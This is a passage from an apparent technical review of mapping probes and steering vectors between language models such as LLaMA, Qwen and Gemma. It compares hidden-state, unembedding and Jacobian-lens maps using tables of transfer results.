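In all twelve combinations of concept, source and target, the transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the target's own above-chance AUC. The transferred steering vector kept 44% to 93% of the native vector's effect, and did worse than the probe in eleven of the twelve. This table gives the results for truthfulness, along with what happened when the researchers moved each vector by the other one's rule:

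| Source and target | Probe, probe rule | Probe, steering rule | Steering, steering rule | Steering, probe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| LLaMA to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Qwen to LLaMA | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Gemma to LLaMA | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.69 | −0.03 |

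Using the wrong rule makes little difference in some rows and ruins the transfer in others. All the failures involve Gemma, whose hidden states seem to vary most in directions unrelated to the concept. The difference between Gemma's hidden states for true and false answers has an AUC of only 0.60 when used as a probe, compared with 0.97 for its best probe. The map into Gemma has to produce the large variations in unrelated directions, so it stretches vectors towards those directions, like the factor of 2 in the earlier example. A probe moved by the steering rule therefore mostly measures something irrelevant.

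The gap between probing and steering is less certain than it seems from the count of eleven out of twelve. A probe with an AUC near 1 can lose much of its separation between the classes while its AUC falls only a little. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the separation directly, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of it and beat steering in nine of the twelve combinations. Nine combinations were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers had set in advance. The twelve combinations also share the same three models, so one unusual model would affect most of them.

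Part of the steering loss could come from the maps. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target model's states on held-out Wikipedia text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Researchers could fit the maps on text closer to these concepts to see how much of the loss remains, but they would have to keep that text separate from the test examples.

Probes also transferred better than steering vectors for a third concept, whether the model will fail to answer a factual question. Transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of the native probes' above-chance AUC. Transferred steering vectors produced 30% to 79% of the increase in "I don't know" answers that native vectors produced among uncertain errors.

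### Maps fitted on unembeddings

A map between two models can be fitted to their unembedding rows instead of their hidden states. If the models share a vocabulary, each has a row for every token, so the rows can be paired without any text. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) first checked whether models in the same family arrange these rows similarly. They computed the cosine similarities among 20,000 tokens in each model and correlated them between models. The correlations were high for the GPT-2 family and for the unembeddings of Llama 3, but low for Gemma 2.

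Emb2Emb uses 100,000 tokens to fit a least-squares map $A$ from one model's unembedding rows to another's. It then multiplies a steering vector from a middle layer of the first model by $A$ and adds the result to a middle layer of the second. Experiments used vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to steer the 8-billion model on seven traits, including sycophancy and refusal, and measured how likely it was to choose the answer that displays the trait. In most cases, this probability changed with the strength of the vector much as it did with the 8-billion model's own vectors. Transferred vectors also reduced toxic text from GPT-2 models about as well as the models' own vectors in most cases.

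Lee and colleagues explain this with the reasoning behind the logit lens, which is that part of a vector added to the residual stream is still present at the unembedding. This reasoning should hold least well in early layers.

An unembedding row scores a hidden state, as a probe does. If $h_B = Mh_A$ and both models give every token the same score, then $u_B\cdot Mh_A = u_A\cdot h_A$ for every state. This implies $M^\top u_B = u_A$, and when $M$ is invertible, $u_B = (M^{-1})^\top u_A$. A map fitted on unembedding rows therefore follows the transfer rule for probes, but Emb2Emb uses it to move steering vectors. With $M = \mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$, it would turn the steering vector $(1,1)$ into $(0.5,\,2)$ instead of $(2,\,0.5)$.

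This does no harm if the models differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, which may be roughly true within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families. In Sadeghi and Becker's test, steering vectors moved by the probe rule also lost little effectiveness from LLaMA to Qwen, but the rule failed when the vectors came from Gemma. Lee and colleagues didn't try to steer Gemma 2, the family whose unembeddings matched worst, so their results don't show whether Emb2Emb also fails there.

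### Rotating Jacobian-lens vectors

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, fitted their maps on Jacobian-lens vectors, which take account of the layers between the hidden state and the unembedding. The title refers to the idea that models trained on different data converge on the same representation of the world. They asked whether a rotation alone can carry one model's lens vectors to another's. To find the best rotation, they used orthogonal Procrustes analysis, which minimises the distance between matched vectors without stretching any direction. (It allows reflections, and if the models differ in width, it rotates only a matched part of each space.)

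The researchers tested 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families. The models have different tokenizers, so the researchers used only words that are a single token in every model. They fitted each map on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no stems with the first set.

For each test word, they rotated the source model's lens vector into the receiving model and added it to the hidden states there. They then measured how the scores of 2,499 other words changed. A vector for "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", for example. The table gives the rank correlation between these side effects and those of the receiver's own vector:

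| Map | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of lens vectors | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map of lens vectors | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation after rescaling each model's axes | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map of unembedding rows | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on mismatched words | 0.00 or less | 0.00 or less |

The row for unembeddings uses the receiver's unembedding vector as the standard. The headline result is that the rotation scores about 92% as high as the best linear map. This is a ratio of two correlations, so it doesn't mean that the rotation preserves 92% of the steering strength. Rescaling each model's axes closes most of the gap between the rotation and the best linear map, so the rotation scores lower mainly because it can't stretch the axes.

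The Jacobian helps most in early layers. At 20% to 33% of the network's depth, linear maps between lens vectors scored 0.85 to 0.86, compared with 0.44 to 0.48 for linear maps between unembeddings. This is consistent with the reasoning about Emb2Emb but doesn't test that method directly, because Emb2Emb moves steering vectors taken from hidden states.

Maps fitted on each word's average hidden state also did well, with a correlation of 0.81 for a rotation and 0.89 for the best linear map. If Murphy and Brostow scored these maps against the receiver's own hidden-state vectors, the correlations aren't strictly comparable with those for the lens. Even so, there is no sign here that lens vectors transfer better between language models than hidden states do.

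On a simpler measure, the rotation did as well as the receiver's own vector. In late layers, the steered word became the receiver's top prediction in 97% to more than 99% of cases, depending on model size, compared with 95% for the receiver's own vector. However, the steering was strong, with an added vector about as long as a typical state's distance from the average state, applied at every position after the first 16. The measure also shows only that steering can make the model say a word, and the study didn't try swaps like the one of "spider" for "ant".

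Shared associations between words could explain some of the agreement, since any model of English would relate "dog" to "puppy". To check this, the researchers compared the models' full tables of similarities between words, using a score that is 0 for unrelated tables and 1 for proportional ones. In late layers the average score was 0.78 for lens vectors and 0.64 for unembeddings. When they removed the part that word co-occurrence and an older set of word vectors could predict, the lens score fell only to 0.72. When they replaced the trained layers with random ones but kept the trained unembedding, the lens score fell to 0.57. Much of the similarity is therefore in the unembedding, but the trained layers add to it.

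### Language vectors in vision models

Murphy and Brostow also rotated lens vectors from language models into models that process images. In one test, Qwen3-VL-2B was given a picture with a dog in each half. They took a language model's vector for another animal or object, subtracted its vector for "dog", and added the rotated result to Qwen3-VL-2B's representation of one half of the picture. Across 24 such pairs of objects, Qwen3-VL-2B named the new object in that half 92% of the time, compared with 100% when they used its own vectors and 0% when they used a rotation fitted on mismatched words.

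On whole images, a rotation of lens vectors succeeded in 80% of tests and a rotation of hidden states in 41%. Much of that difference came from the cluttered pictures used to compute the hidden states. With clean pictures of single objects and a different set of words for fitting, lens vectors succeeded in 58% of tests and hidden states in 47%. Random directions and mismatched rotations succeeded in less than 1%.

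Qwen3-VL learned from images paired with text, so the researchers also tested image classifiers that had never seen any text. Lens vectors rotated from the language model to the classifier had 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vectors, and those rotated from the classifier to the language model had 20% of the effect of the language model's own. Rotated hidden states did better by this measure, at 26% and 44%, but the native hidden-state vectors were weaker to begin with. In absolute terms, the rotated lens vectors had slightly larger effects in both directions.

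### Why a rotation might be enough

Murphy and Brostow's explanation starts from normalisation. If we stretched a model's hidden states by the same $M = \mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$, RMSNorm would remove the stretch from $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, because it rescales every state to the same length. But $(1,1)$ would become $(2,\,0.5)$, which has a different direction. No fixed matrix applied after the normalisation could correct this third state without changing the first two. Rotations avoid this problem because they preserve every state's length, so a later matrix can undo them.

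A model with RMSNorm therefore can't store its states in stretched coordinates and still compute the same function. This makes the angles between its lens vectors meaningful, but two separately trained models could still have different angles. Murphy and Brostow acknowledge this gap. They suggest that models learn the same relations among concepts because they learn from the same world, but they leave this idea for others to test.

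### Texts or tokens

The main practical difference between the methods is what the two models need to have in common:

| Study | Map fitted on | What the models share | What transferred | Compared with native vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Hidden states | Texts and tokenizer | Probes | Similar accuracy |
| | | | Language vectors | Similar for some languages, almost no effect for others |
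| Sadeghi and Becker | Hidden states | Texts | Probes | 81–91% |
| | | | Truthfulness and sentiment vectors | 44–93% |
| Lee and colleagues | Unembedding rows | Vocabulary | Trait and toxicity vectors | Similar in most cases |
| Murphy and Brostow | Lens vectors | Some single-token words | Vectors for single words | Side effects correlate at 0.72–0.78 |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Maps fitted on hidden states can connect models with no tokens in common, but they depend on the choice of texts and may miss concepts that are rare in those texts. Maps fitted on token vectors give rare words as much weight as common ones. Emb2Emb needs no text. Lens vectors require a fitted Jacobian for each model, but the two models don't have to read the same texts.

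Nobody in these studies tried both kinds of map on the same trait vectors. Moving Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness vectors with a map fitted on lens vectors would be a useful test, because truthfulness doesn't consist of saying a particular word.

### The same effect from different representations

When a transferred vector steers the new model, the map has matched a direction that affects a concept in A with one that affects it in B. That direction may not be the one along which B's own states vary with the concept. Suppose B's judgement of a review depends only on the second entry of its hidden state, but positive reviews also tend to have a higher first entry. B's native steering vector might be $(3,1)$ and the transferred vector $(-1,3)$. They are at right angles, yet both make B's judgement more positive.

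Sadeghi and Becker found something similar when they transferred sentiment vectors from LLaMA and Qwen into Gemma. The transferred vectors had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, no closer than vectors computed from randomly shuffled labels, but they still had 72% and 70% of its effect. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that most of Gemma's own vector lies along directions that don't carry sentiment, and that the transferred vectors don't lie along those directions.

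Even where the two models' directions agree, these are only a few directions among thousands. The maps for truthfulness explained at most 26% of the variance in the target model's states on those texts, yet the steering vectors still worked. Murphy and Brostow found that when two language models each use their own lens vector for the same word, the side effects on other words have a correlation of only about 0.45, so the models don't respond to the word in the same way.

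Chen and colleagues used the same pair of Gemma models to test adding a mapped vector to a hidden state and replacing the whole state, which is a harder test. For some languages, the mapped vectors worked about as well as native ones, but replacing the larger model's hidden states with ones mapped from the smaller model raised its next-token loss by 39%.
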